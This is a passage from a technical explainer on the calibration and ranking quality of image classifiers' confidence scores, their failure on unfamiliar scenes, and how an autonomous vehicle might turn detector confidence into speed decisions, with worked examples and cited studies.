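Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in ten of the fifteen image tests. Matrix scaling, a far more flexible method, recombines all the logits before the softmax. For a hundred classes it has 10,100 parameters, which Guo and colleagues fitted on 5,000 held-out images. It overfitted and raised the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5 to 25.5 percent. When they fitted a separate multiplier for each class, the multipliers were nearly equal, which suggests that most of the miscalibration in these networks was overconfidence across all classes.

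### From the 2017 finding to newer networks

In 2017, Guo and colleagues described this overconfidence as a feature of modern networks. The 5-layer network in the table uses a 1998 design, and its average confidence was close to its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Most of the networks they tested had an ECE between 4 and 10 percent. Larger networks tended to be worse calibrated, so it was reasonable to expect calibration to keep getting worse as networks grew.

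By 2021 that expectation looked wrong. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found several recent families that were both more accurate and better calibrated than those of 2017. The earlier networks relied on convolution, which slides small filters across the image. Two of the best new families, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, do not use it. Larger models within a family still tended to have a somewhat higher ECE, but they made fewer errors. The new families kept their calibration advantage after temperature scaling, so lower average overconfidence does not fully explain it.

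Minderer and colleagues found that the amount of training data had little effect on calibration after temperature scaling. They compared versions of one network first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and the ECE after scaling stayed between 1.82 and 1.85 percent. They speculate that the design of the network matters more. They also tested CLIP, a vision-language model trained on pictures paired with text, which classifies a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes. CLIP was well calibrated for its accuracy without training on the ImageNet classes.

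In *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) trained new classifiers on the output of two frozen pretrained networks, BiT and CoAtNet. This is a common way to adapt a large model to a small task. Across three versions of the CIFAR images, the uncorrected ECE ranged from 2.8 to 23.2 percent. Isotonic regression reduced it to between 0.2 and 3.9 percent.

The classifier with the 23.2 percent calibration error was right on 80.2 percent of images, so overconfidence alone would have required an average confidence above 100 percent. It must have been largely underconfident, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found. A designer therefore can't assume which way a network errs, even when most of it comes from a well-calibrated family. BiT, CoAtNet and CLIP date from 2020 and 2021, so these results can't replace measurements on the vision and vision-language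 models of 2026.

### Why better calibration may change no decision

A controller that acts on the classifier's answer only when the score reaches a threshold uses selective prediction. Its coverage is the share of inputs on which it acts, and its selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the 10,000-frame example, a threshold of 0.9 keeps the top group. Coverage is 90 percent, and the risk is 180 errors in 9,000 frames, or 2 percent. The vehicle takes its fallback action on the other 1,000 frames, which include 500 of the 680 errors. The classifier is right on the remaining 500, so the vehicle slows down unnecessarily on those frames.

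The threshold depends on ranking quality, meaning that wrong answers should score lower than right ones, whatever the absolute values. Calibration does not guarantee this. The vague forecaster that gives every frame 0.932 has an ECE of zero, but no threshold on its score can flag an error without rejecting every frame.

Conversely, a correction can improve calibration without changing any decision. In the two-class example, a temperature of 1.23 turns a raw score of 0.90 into 0.86. If the engineer moves the threshold to 0.86, the vehicle slows on the same 1,000 frames and lets the same 180 errors through. Any correction that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the decisions unchanged if the threshold moves to match. Calibration still matters when a designer sets the threshold by weighing the harm from errors against the harm from delays, because that requires accurate probabilities.

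With two classes, temperature scaling always keeps frames in the same order of confidence, because confidence rises with the gap between the logits and dividing every gap by T leaves the larger gap larger. With three or more classes, the order can change. Suppose one frame has probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and another has 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. At a temperature of 2, the first frame's confidence falls to 0.52 and the second's falls further, to 0.47, because the higher temperature gives more weight to the second frame's two weaker classes. A threshold set between the two frames' confidences would accept only the second frame before scaling and only the first afterward. An engineer can avoid such swaps by ranking frames by the gap between their two largest logits, which gives the same order at any temperature.

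Leaving the threshold where it was after a correction can do harm. Gharoun and colleagues accepted an answer if its entropy was below a fixed limit, and applied the same limit to corrected and uncorrected scores. These are their results for the BiT network on CIFAR-100 images grouped into 20 broad classes, at a limit of 0.3:

| | ECE | Coverage | Accepted errors, share of all images | Selective risk |
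|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 9.7% | 43.8% | 1.7% | 3.9% |
| Isotonic regression | 2.0% | 55.5% | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| Dual calibration | 6.5% | 46.5% | 1.5% | 3.3% |

Isotonic regression cut the calibration error by four fifths but nearly doubled the number of confident mistakes. It also raised coverage, so the mistake counts are not directly comparable. At a stricter limit of 0.2, it accepted 39.1 percent of images, with errors on 0.9 percent. Linear interpolation between its two results gives errors of about 1.6 percent at 43.8 percent coverage, slightly below the uncorrected figure. Confident mistakes increased because the correction raised the confidence of a cautious network and more images passed the old limit, not because the ranking got worse.

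Gharoun and colleagues' own method, dual calibration, compares an image with similar ones in the calibration data and deliberately lowers the confidence if they suggest that the answer is wrong. This makes its ECE about three times that of isotonic regression. At 46.5 percent coverage, a straight-line estimate puts accepted errors at about 2.0 percent for isotonic regression, against 1.5 percent for dual calibration. The true advantage may be smaller, since errors usually become more frequent as coverage grows and a straight line then overstates them between its endpoints. Even so, dual calibration was at least as good at keeping errors out, despite being less well calibrated.

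### Measuring ranking quality

The usual summary of ranking quality is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of right answers a rule accepts against the share of wrong answers it accepts, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score unrelated to errors has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1.

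The 10,000 frames contain 9,320 right answers and 680 wrong ones, which make 6,337,600 pairs:

| Right answer in | Wrong answer in | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top group | Lower group | 4,410,000 | 1 |
| Top group | Top group | 1,587,600 | ½ |
| Lower group | Lower group | 250,000 | ½ |
| Lower group | Top group | 90,000 | 0 |

The credits add up to 5,328,800, so the AUROC is 0.84. Changing the two confidences to 0.98 and 0.50 would leave it at 0.84, while giving every frame the same confidence would reduce it to 0.5.

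The AUROC is a poor guide for choosing between classifiers because each classifier makes different errors. Suppose a developer reduces the errors in the lower group from 500 to 100, while the top group still has 180. The new classifier is better in every respect that matters on the road, but its AUROC drops to 0.63 because the developer removed errors that were easy to flag, and most of the remaining errors are confident ones.

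A risk-coverage curve avoids this problem by showing the error rate the vehicle would face. The engineer sorts the frames from highest to lowest score, accepts more and more of them, and plots the selective risk at each coverage. The table compares the example with a perfect score and a constant one, assuming that the controller picks at random among tied frames.

| Coverage | Perfect score | Example | Constant score |
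|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| 90% | 0% | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| 95% | 1.9% | 4.5% | 6.8% |
| 100% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% |

In the example, cutting coverage from 100 to 90 percent removes most of the risk, but cutting it further doesn't help because all frames in the top group have the same score. A vehicle that needs an error rate of 1 percent cannot reach it with this score, however often it slows down. It needs a score that separates some of the 180 confident errors from the right answers in the same group.

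### Whether other scores beat the maximum

The maximum softmax value needs no further computation, so it is the natural baseline for any other score. In a 2017 paper, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed using it to detect a classifier's errors.

Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, compared it with four alternatives on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. For each threshold, they calculated the share of all images that got a confident wrong answer (the remaining error) and the share that got a confident right answer (the remaining accuracy). At a threshold of 0.9, the 10,000-frame example has a remaining error of 1.8 percent and a remaining accuracy of 88.2 percent. They plotted the two quantities against each other over 200 thresholds, so a method gained nothing by merely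 reporting lower confidence.

Ensembles gave the best results on all three sets of images. Henne and colleagues used seven networks, though five did almost as well. On the digits, a suitable threshold could reduce the remaining error from 0.3 to less than 0.1 percent with little loss. Part of the ensembles' advantage may come from better answers rather than better ranking by confidence, since averaging several networks can also change the chosen class.

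The other alternatives are harder to judge. One trains an extra output that estimates whether the answer is right. During training, the network can improve its answer by reporting low confidence, which mixes in the correct label, but training also penalizes low confidence. Henne and colleagues thought this method promising, but they ran it on a larger network than the other methods because it worked better there. Another, evidential deep learning, replaces softmax with an output that also represents how much evidence supports each class. It performed so poorly on the traffic signs that Henne and colleagues left those results out.

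Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, propose a score that needs only one network. They compute a centroid for each class by averaging the softmax vectors of its correctly classified training images. For a new image, they measure the straight-line distance between its softmax vector and the centroid of the predicted class, and reject the answer if the distance exceeds a threshold. With a network trained on handwritten digits, tightening the threshold from 0.8 to 0.05 raised the ratio of right to wrong answers from 64:1 to 632:1, but also discarded over 8 percent of the right ones. It isn't clear whether this improvement would hold on new images, because Sikar and colleagues describe the data as test images in the text and as training images in the caption. They also don't compare the distance with the maximum softmax value.

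Geometry suggests that the two scores differ little. The ten digit centroids lie between 1.37 and 1.40 apart. This is close to √2, or about 1.41, the distance between two vectors that each put all the probability on a different class. Each centroid is therefore almost at such a corner. If k is the predicted class, the distance from a softmax vector to its corner is

$$d = \sqrt{(1-p_k)^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} p_j^2}$$

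The square of the distance d is the Brier score that the prediction would receive if it were right. With two classes, d is √2 times (1 − confidence), so it ranks images exactly as confidence does. With ten classes, d ranges from 1.05 times (1 − confidence), when the remaining probability is spread evenly, to 1.41 times, when it is all on one other class. A distance threshold of 0.05 is then roughly a confidence threshold of 0.95 to 0.96. *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix* (2024) shows the same relation for two digits, where the classes with the highest softmax values have the nearest centroids.

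Among images classified with equal confidence, the distance is larger when one rival class holds most of the remaining probability. A vector of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 is 0.56 from its corner, while one of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 is 0.49 away. Only a comparison at equal coverage could show whether this small difference helps catch more errors.

An earlier paper, *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?* (Sikar, Garcez and colleagues, 2024), appears to offer much stronger evidence. It sets each class's threshold at the smallest distance found for a wrong answer, so every answer below the threshold should be right. Only 4 of 9,838 correctly classified test digits fell beyond their thresholds, so the method seemed to separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

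The paper must have measured the distance to the true class, because some wrong answers were 1.40 from the centroid, and with ten classes a softmax vector can be at most 0.95 from the corner of its own predicted class. When an answer is wrong, the true class has at most half the probability, so the vector is at least 0.71 from the true class's corner. Any right answer with a confidence above 0.5 is closer than that. The separation between right and wrong answers therefore follows from arithmetic, and a vehicle cannot reproduce it because it does not know the true class.

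In use, the vehicle can measure only the distance to the predicted class. With a threshold of 0.7 on that distance, the network in the 2025 paper accepted 99.9 percent of the digits, although it misclassified about 1.5 percent of them. A digit that the network confidently misclassifies lies close to the centroid of the wrong class, so it passes the threshold. Even at the strictest threshold, 0.05, the network accepted 39 percent of a set of handwritten letters as digits.

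## Why confidence fails on unfamiliar scenes

Most of the tests so far used new images of the same kind as the training images. Vehicles also encounter weather, roads and objects that were missing from the training set, which researchers call distribution shift. A classifier can still identify a pedestrian in fog correctly, because pedestrians are a known class, and its confidence can still match its accuracy. But if a sofa on the motorway belongs to none of the classes, any label the classifier gives it is wrong, so any confidence above zero is too high.

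### An answer for every object

A softmax classifier cannot give an unfamiliar scene zero confidence, because the largest of its K probabilities is always at least 1/K, or 0.33 for a classifier whose only classes are clear road, pedestrian and debris. Developers train most networks as if every input belonged to a known category, which Rahman and colleagues call the closed-world assumption.

A controller could still recognise a sofa on the road as unfamiliar if the classifier gave it nearly equal logits for all the known classes. Ordinary training doesn't encourage this, because the loss is computed only on labelled pictures of those classes. Adding an "other" class helps with objects that resemble the pictures in it, but no collection of pictures covers every object that could end up on a road.

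In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters. With most of the methods they compared, the networks classified the letters as digits with high confidence. In a harder test, classifiers learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences and were then tested on a mixture that included sixty classes they had not seen. Even with the best method, fewer than 65 percent of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

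### Why confidence can grow with distance

Part of the explanation lies in how the logits behave away from the training data. Take an invented classifier that tells pedestrians from posts by one measurement, x. Its logits are x/2 for "pedestrian" and −x/2 for "post", so the probability of "pedestrian" is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

All the training pictures had values of x between −2 and 2. The confidence is 0.88 at x = 2, 0.993 at x = 5, and 0.99995 at x = 10, which is five times as far from the boundary as the farthest training picture. The object at x = 10 might be the side of a lorry. Training set the position of the boundary and the slope of the logits, but the confidence formula doesn't account for where the training data ended.

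Many image networks behave like this simple classifier once the input is extreme enough. They use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what follows from this. Multiply an input x by an ever larger number α. Because there are finitely many regions, and each is convex, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on each logit changes at a constant rate, so the fastest-growing logit pulls away from the others without limit:

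$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \; \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1 \quad \text{for almost every } x$$

Here f_k is the logit of class k. The theorem has several conditions:

- The network must be piecewise linear. This covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or the similar "leaky" ReLU, along with average and max pooling. It leaves out vision transformers, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.
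- No region may give two classes exactly the same slopes. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network.
- "Almost every" allows for exceptional directions. If the invented classifier had a second measurement that neither logit used, changing only that measurement would leave the confidence where it was.
- The input must be able to grow without limit.

Camera images don't meet the last condition because their pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) repeats the caveat. For camera images, the theorem explains why high confidence far from the training data is unsurprising, but does not guarantee it.

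Temperature scaling only moves the problem to larger x. A temperature of 2 lowers the invented classifier's confidence to 0.993 at x = 10, but its confidence rises to 0.99995 at x = 20. A confidence threshold does not help either, because these inputs pass it.

High confidence on unfamiliar inputs comes more from the logits than from softmax. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that fade with distance from the training examples. Far from all the training examples, the logits approach zero and softmax gives each class nearly equal probability. They give a formula for the distance needed. With three classes, a fading rate of 1 and class weights that differ by at most 10 in total, confidence is within 0.01 of 1/3 once the nearest training example is 2.4 units away. For ordinary networks, they propose adding noise images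 to the training set and penalizing confidence on them. This also lowered confidence on unrelated photographs, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar.

### How calibration decays

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether confidence falls along with accuracy when the classes stay the same and only the conditions change. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to test photographs at five strengths each. They compared plain softmax and temperature scaling with two methods that average several predictions. The first was an ensemble of ten networks, and the second was Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly on the same image and switches off a random selection of its units each time.

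The table gives their ECE in percent. A quarter of the distorted test sets had an error above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

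Temperature scaling still beat plain softmax on these images, but it helped much less as the distortion grew. The engineer fits the temperature on clean images, so it contains no information about fog. If fog lowers accuracy from 98 to 80 percent but barely changes the logits, the corrected confidence stays near 0.98. Temperature scaling can also make calibration worse. On ad-click records with some entries scrambled, it raised the median ECE from 9.7 to 11.3 percent.

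Minderer and colleagues found that as images became less familiar, calibration decayed more slowly in two newer network families, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, than in the others they tested. Larger models were also better calibrated than smaller ones on unfamiliar images, although they were worse calibrated on familiar ones.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied natural changes, such as X-rays from different scanners and wildlife photographs from new places, because artificial blur may be a poor guide to real changes of scene. They trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks. Classifiers built on a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers applied.

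For a single network, the most effective measure was to add pictures of textures, unrelated to the task, to the data used to fit the confidence correction. When Roschewitz and colleagues added about a tenth as many texture pictures as there were images in that data, temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data. However, calibration often got worse on familiar images, which make up most of what a vehicle sees.

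Using a foundation model does not guarantee reliable confidence on unfamiliar scenes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested foundation models on satellite images with added cloud. Under heavy cloud, one model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 40.0 percent before temperature scaling and 40.3 percent after. Ensembles removed only part of the error. Replacing the final classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that accounts for distance from the training data, roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy.

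### What extra networks and detectors add

Ensembles have kept their lead since 2019, but they still leave a large error. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) followed the protocol of Ovadia and colleagues with an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The tests used clean images, images with the strongest distortions, and photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the network's ten classes. For the house numbers, the AUROC is the probability that the classifier is more uncertain about a random house number than about a random CIFAR-10 picture. In the table, k is the number of networks or dropout samples.

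| Method | Runs per image | Networks stored | ECE, clean | ECE, distorted | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single softmax | 1 | 1 | 3.4% | 32.3% | 0.893 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | k | 1 | 2.1% | 25.1% | 0.884 |
| Ensemble | k | k | 0.7% | 20.6% | 0.924 |
| BatchEnsemble | 1 batched run | about 1 | 3.2% | 30.8% | 0.888 |

The single network classified 56 percent of the distorted images correctly. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 88 percent. The ensemble cut the calibration error by about a third but was only slightly more accurate, at 57.5 percent.

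On the house-number pictures, the softmax confidence of a single network was already far better than chance. With the threshold set so that 95 percent of one kind of picture was recognised, the single network mistook 32 percent of the other kind for it, and the ensemble mistook 20 percent. Dropout did not improve the results on this test. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) likewise reports that dropout sampling lowered calibration error on familiar data but hurt performance on unfamiliar data.

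The ensemble's advantage comes from disagreement between its members. The disagreement term from the entropy formula averaged 0.04 on clean images, 0.18 on distorted ones and 0.28 on house numbers. BatchEnsemble is designed to get the same effect with fewer weights, by having all members share one set with small individual adjustments. Its disagreement term never rose above 0.01, and its results were close to those of a single network. Zamyatin and colleagues caution that earlier work got better results from BatchEnsemble with larger networks and longer training.

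A vehicle keeps moving while the extra runs finish. If one run takes 30 milliseconds and the car travels at 20 metres per second, five runs in a row take 0.15 seconds, or 3 metres of road. Ovadia and colleagues used 128 dropout samples for photographs, which would take 3.8 seconds, or 77 metres, but they found that most of the benefit came from the first five networks or samples. Running five networks side by side avoids the added delay but requires more hardware.

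Other detectors need only one run. An energy score uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards:

$$E = -\log\left(e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

The logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 from the first worked case have an energy of −2.4. Logits of −8.0, −9.0 and −9.9 give exactly the same softmax probabilities but an energy of 7.6, which suggests that no class fits well. Calculating the energy adds negligible computation. However, the energy score has the same problem that Hein and colleagues identified. For the pedestrian-and-post classifier, energy falls from −1.1 at x = 2 to −5.0 at x = 10, so a detector that treats low energy as a sign of familiarity would rate the lorry as more familiar than any training picture.

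Feature-based detectors instead compare the network's internal values for an image with those from the training images, and raise an alarm if the nearest match is too far away. Rahman and colleagues describe a variant that stores a compact summary of the training values. For x = 10, these detectors would measure a distance of 8 units to the nearest training example. They need memory to store the values and time to search them, and they miss a new object if the network has learned to ignore whatever makes it unusual.

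Roschewitz and colleagues tested both ideas as ways to adjust confidence. The energy-based method had no significant advantage over temperature scaling once both used the texture pictures. Adding feature distance clearly helped on mammograms, made little difference on many tasks, and worsened calibration in some tests on tissue slides. These experiments used known classes in new conditions, so they don't show how well either detector would pick out a sofa. Ovadia and colleagues point out that it is difficult to compare detectors fairly on unknown objects, because only some are trained on examples of the unfamiliar data.

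### Objects that never get a score

All these methods require a score from the network. If the network misses a pedestrian, it produces no score for them, so a rule that slows the car for low-confidence detections won't slow it for that pedestrian.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), by Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports such a failure on a real road. The group ran five object detectors on images from a test car as it approached a stop sign partly hidden by a person standing in front of it. A human driver controlled the car throughout. The group averaged the detectors' confidence that the sign was there, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. They required the average to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, and to stay at least that high afterwards.

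In the run at 25 mph, the five detectors' average confidence stayed at or near zero from 39 metres down to 19, roughly the stopping distance. It passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres. With the one-second reaction time and dry road that the group assumed, a car that began responding there would stop about 7 metres beyond the sign. Disagreement between the detectors was also close to zero while all five missed the sign, so an ensemble that relied on disagreement would not have given a warning.

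Some monitors try to detect missed objects directly. Rahman and colleagues describe a system that compares the objects found by two cameras and also tracks each object between frames, flagging any that vanish. At 25 mph, tracking could not have raised the alarm because there was no earlier detection to lose. A second camera mounted beside the first might have had the same obstructed view.

### Successive frames share their errors

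Repeated looks at the scene offer less protection than they seem to, because the person, the sign and the light barely change from one picture to the next and the networks don't change at all. A car at 25 mph takes 1.8 seconds to travel from 39 to 19 metres, so a camera taking 30 pictures a second would have taken about 54 over that distance. The detectors' average stayed near zero throughout.

If a classifier is wrong on 2 percent of frames and its errors are independent, the chance of ten wrong frames in a row is about 1 in 10¹⁷. If a wrong frame is instead followed by another wrong one 95 percent of the time, the chance is 0.02 × 0.95⁹, or 1.3 percent. Ten confident frames then provide little more evidence than one. At 30 frames a second, they span only a third of a second, during which the view of an unfamiliar object hardly changes. Calibration does not prevent this, since a classifier's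 confidence can match its error rate over a year of driving even if its errors occur in long runs.

### Confidence that reverses on approach

Errors that persist can also begin suddenly. In the 10 mph run past the same partly hidden sign, the detectors did well at first. Their average confidence rose from near zero at about 37 metres, passed 0.75 at about 28 metres, and generally stayed high until about 12 metres. Near 10 metres it dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15. It climbed back above 0.75 at about 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of roughly 6 metres.

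Since any score below 0.20 counted as zero, an average of 0.15 means that at least two of the five detectors reported no sign. The driver slowed to around 5 mph during the approach, so the car took between 0.7 and 1.3 seconds to cover the 3 metres from the drop to the recovery. Vassilev and colleagues call the loss inexplicable. The person may have covered more of the sign from that position, which would help explain the drop, but it would still be a problem for a controller.

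The sign was unaltered in both road runs. The group tested signs with changed colours and textures only in simulation, where confidence also rose and fell repeatedly. Confidence also rose and then fell in one simulated run with an unaltered sign, but that run combined rain and darkness with an ambulance hiding part of the sign. Average confidence reached 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 at 13.55, and passed 0.75 only at about 12.55. The simulated car was travelling at 30 mph and needed 25.55 metres to stop.

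The two road runs show that getting closer to an object does not guarantee a steadier score. They included only one kind of sign, so they cannot show how often such reversals happen. The detectors were also general-purpose models that the group had not trained for driving, so a production vehicle may do better.

The effect of a reversal on the vehicle depends on the control rule. If the car slows whenever detector confidence is low, the drop at 10 metres makes it drive more cautiously, but if it brakes for a stop sign only while confidence in the sign is above 0.75, the same drop makes it release the brakes. At 10 mph the detectors recovered with about a metre to spare, but at 25 mph a drop 10 metres from the sign would have come in the middle of braking.

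A controller could keep a detected sign in memory for a few seconds after its score falls. That would have bridged the gap in the 10 mph run, but it would also make the car keep braking after a false detection. It would not have helped in the 25 mph run, where the sign wasn't detected until the car was too close to stop.

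## From a confidence score to a speed

A stop sign that the detectors first recognise at 13 metres is too close for a car travelling at 25 mph, but not for one at walking pace. The controller cannot improve the detectors while driving, but it can choose the speed, so it needs a rule for how low the detectors' confidence must be to justify slowing down.

### How much doubt justifies slowing down

Suppose the car can either keep its speed or slow down. Slowing costs s in delay and discomfort, whether or not anything is in the way. If there is an obstacle, a crash costs C at full speed and R at low speed. With an obstacle probability of q, keeping speed has an expected cost of qC and slowing has one of s + qR. Slowing is cheaper when

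$$q > \frac{s}{C - R}$$

With s = 1, C = 1,000 and R = 50, the threshold is 1/950, or about 0.001. If the classifier assigns a 99.8 percent probability to a clear road, the probability of an obstacle is 0.002. The expected loss is 2.0 for keeping speed and 1.1 for slowing, so the car should slow down despite the classifier's high confidence. At 99.9 percent, the expected loss is 1.00 for keeping speed and 1.05 for slowing, so the car can keep its speed.

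The confidence threshold of 0.9 in earlier examples would be right only if slowing down reduced the loss in a crash by ten times the loss from slowing down itself, even though the threshold looks strict by everyday standards. In the 10,000-frame example, the classifier was wrong on 2 percent of the frames in its top group. If all those errors were missed obstacles, the average loss would be 20 for keeping speed and 2 for slowing, so the car should never drive at full speed based on that classifier's output alone.

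The threshold also depends on the situation. If the obstacle is already so close that slowing only reduces the loss from a crash from 1,000 to 900, the threshold rises to 0.01. If the fallback is hard braking in traffic, with s = 20, it rises to 0.02. If the vehicle can also make a full stop, which avoids the crash but carries a loss of 20, the expected loss is lowest at full speed up to a probability of 0.001, at low speed from there to 0.38, and with a stop above that.

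*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) applies the same trade-off to each box a detector proposes. The user sets λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object. If a box shows a real object with probability p, dropping it has an expected loss of λp and keeping it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system keeps the box when p is at least 1/(1 + λ). Setting λ to 949 reproduces the car's threshold of 1/950, because slowing for a real obstacle reduces the loss by a net 949 and slowing for nothing adds 1.

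Reducing misses can produce many false alarms. Taylor and colleagues used a method with a statistical guarantee to lower a plain score threshold until the detector missed no more than 20 percent of objects. The detector then raised 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image in fog, rain, snow and sand, and 43 to 117 per image on night images from another collection. A car that slowed for every false alarm would hardly move, so the controller would have to ignore boxes outside the car's path. These figures are for the plain threshold, and the planned evaluation of the λ rule has not been done yet.

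### Checking a probability of 0.001

A threshold of 0.001 is useful only if roughly one in a thousand frames with that score contains an obstacle. A sample of 1,000 frames is too small to distinguish that rate reliably from 0.002. If the true rate is 0.001, a sample of 1,000 independent frames contains no obstacles 37 percent of the time and three or more 8 percent of the time. If the true rate is 0.002, the figures are 14 and 32 percent.

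An engineer who finds exactly one obstacle can say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate lies between about 0.00003 and 0.0056. The car might need to slow down on all these frames or on none. Showing that the rate is below 1/950 takes about 2,850 frames with no obstacles. Measuring a rate of 0.001 to within a fifth takes about 100 obstacles, or 100,000 frames. A camera records that many in under an hour, but the test drive would have to be far longer because errors repeat across successive frames.

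The usual corrections don't solve this. In the two-class example, the best temperature was 1.23, which raises an obstacle probability from 0.001 to 0.0036. This modest correction, fitted mostly on less extreme scores, is enough to reverse the decision. Histogram binning is no better, because the share of obstacles in a bin of 1,000 frames could easily be 0, 0.001 or 0.002 by chance. Even an expected calibration error of 0.01 is ten times the threshold.

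A second sensor can help avoid the problem, because larger error rates are easier to measure. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 50, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle only once in 2,500. The difficulty is then in showing that the misses are independent, since both sensors may miss an object with an unusual shape.

### The speed that a clear distance allows

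Some systems can estimate how far ahead the road is clear, which gives the controller a more direct route to a speed. Call that distance d. A car at speed v covers vt during a delay of t seconds for computing and applying the brakes, and then v²/(2a) while braking at a deceleration of a. It can stop just in time if the two add up to d:

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = d \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad}$$

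With a = 6 m/s² and t = 0.5 s, 20 metres of clear road permits a speed of 12.8 metres per second, or about 46 km/h. The table also shows the effects of a slippery road and a longer delay.

| Clear distance | a = 6 m/s², t = 0.5 s | a = 3 m/s², t = 0.5 s | a = 6 m/s², t = 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 19 km/h | 15 km/h | 10 km/h |
| 10 m | 30 km/h | 23 km/h | 19 km/h |
| 20 m | 46 km/h | 34 km/h | 32 km/h |
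| 40 m | 69 km/h | 51 km/h | 53 km/h |

Halving the clear distance from 20 to 10 metres cuts the permitted speed by about a third. At short distances the delay matters more than the road surface, because the car covers much of the available distance before it brakes.

Vassilev and colleagues built their stop-sign test on the same calculation. At 30 mph, with a one-second reaction time, they put the stopping distance at 25.84 metres on dry asphalt and 50.72 metres on wet. A detector's confidence in the sign could be the same on both roads, so the controller also needs data on the road surface. They add that their confidence thresholds suit one manoeuvre and are not a general safety standard. A warehouse robot might be able to use a lower threshold than a car.

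The cost rule can help define "clear". Suppose the lane is divided into five-metre strips whose obstacle probabilities, from nearest to farthest, are 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0.0006. The running total is 0.0006 after three strips and 0.0012 after four. With a limit of 0.001, the road counts as clear for 15 metres, which permits 39 km/h. If each probability is right, the total is never less than the chance of an obstacle somewhere in those strips, even if their errors are correlated.

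This rule covers only stationary objects. A person on the pavement can step into a lane that was clear a moment earlier, and an oncoming car shortens the distance as it approaches. Missing an object does the most harm, because it makes d too long, which lets the car drive faster.

### Control rules compared

The simplest rule is to switch to a lower speed when confidence falls below a hard threshold. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) describes a system that applies this kind of threshold to individual objects, flagging an object as uncertain when the detector's confidence in it falls below a set value. A controller can then respond to an uncertain object in the vehicle's lane and ignore one on the far pavement.

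Graded tiers replace the single drop in speed with several smaller ones, as in the racing car of Manchingal and colleagues. Another option is to give each class a suitable speed and average the speeds, weighted by the class probabilities. The driving network TransFuser++ averages its candidate speeds in this way. With speeds of 50 km/h for clear road, 20 for debris and 0 for a pedestrian, the softmax vector from the first example (0.66, 0.10 and 0.24 respectively) gives 35 km/h. This is too fast if there is a pedestrian and slower than necessary if the road is clear.

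A smooth rule can also take costs into account. Suppose time on the road costs A/v, and a crash costs Bv² because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. The expected cost A/v + qBv² is lowest at

$$v = \left(\frac{A}{2qB}\right)^{1/3}$$

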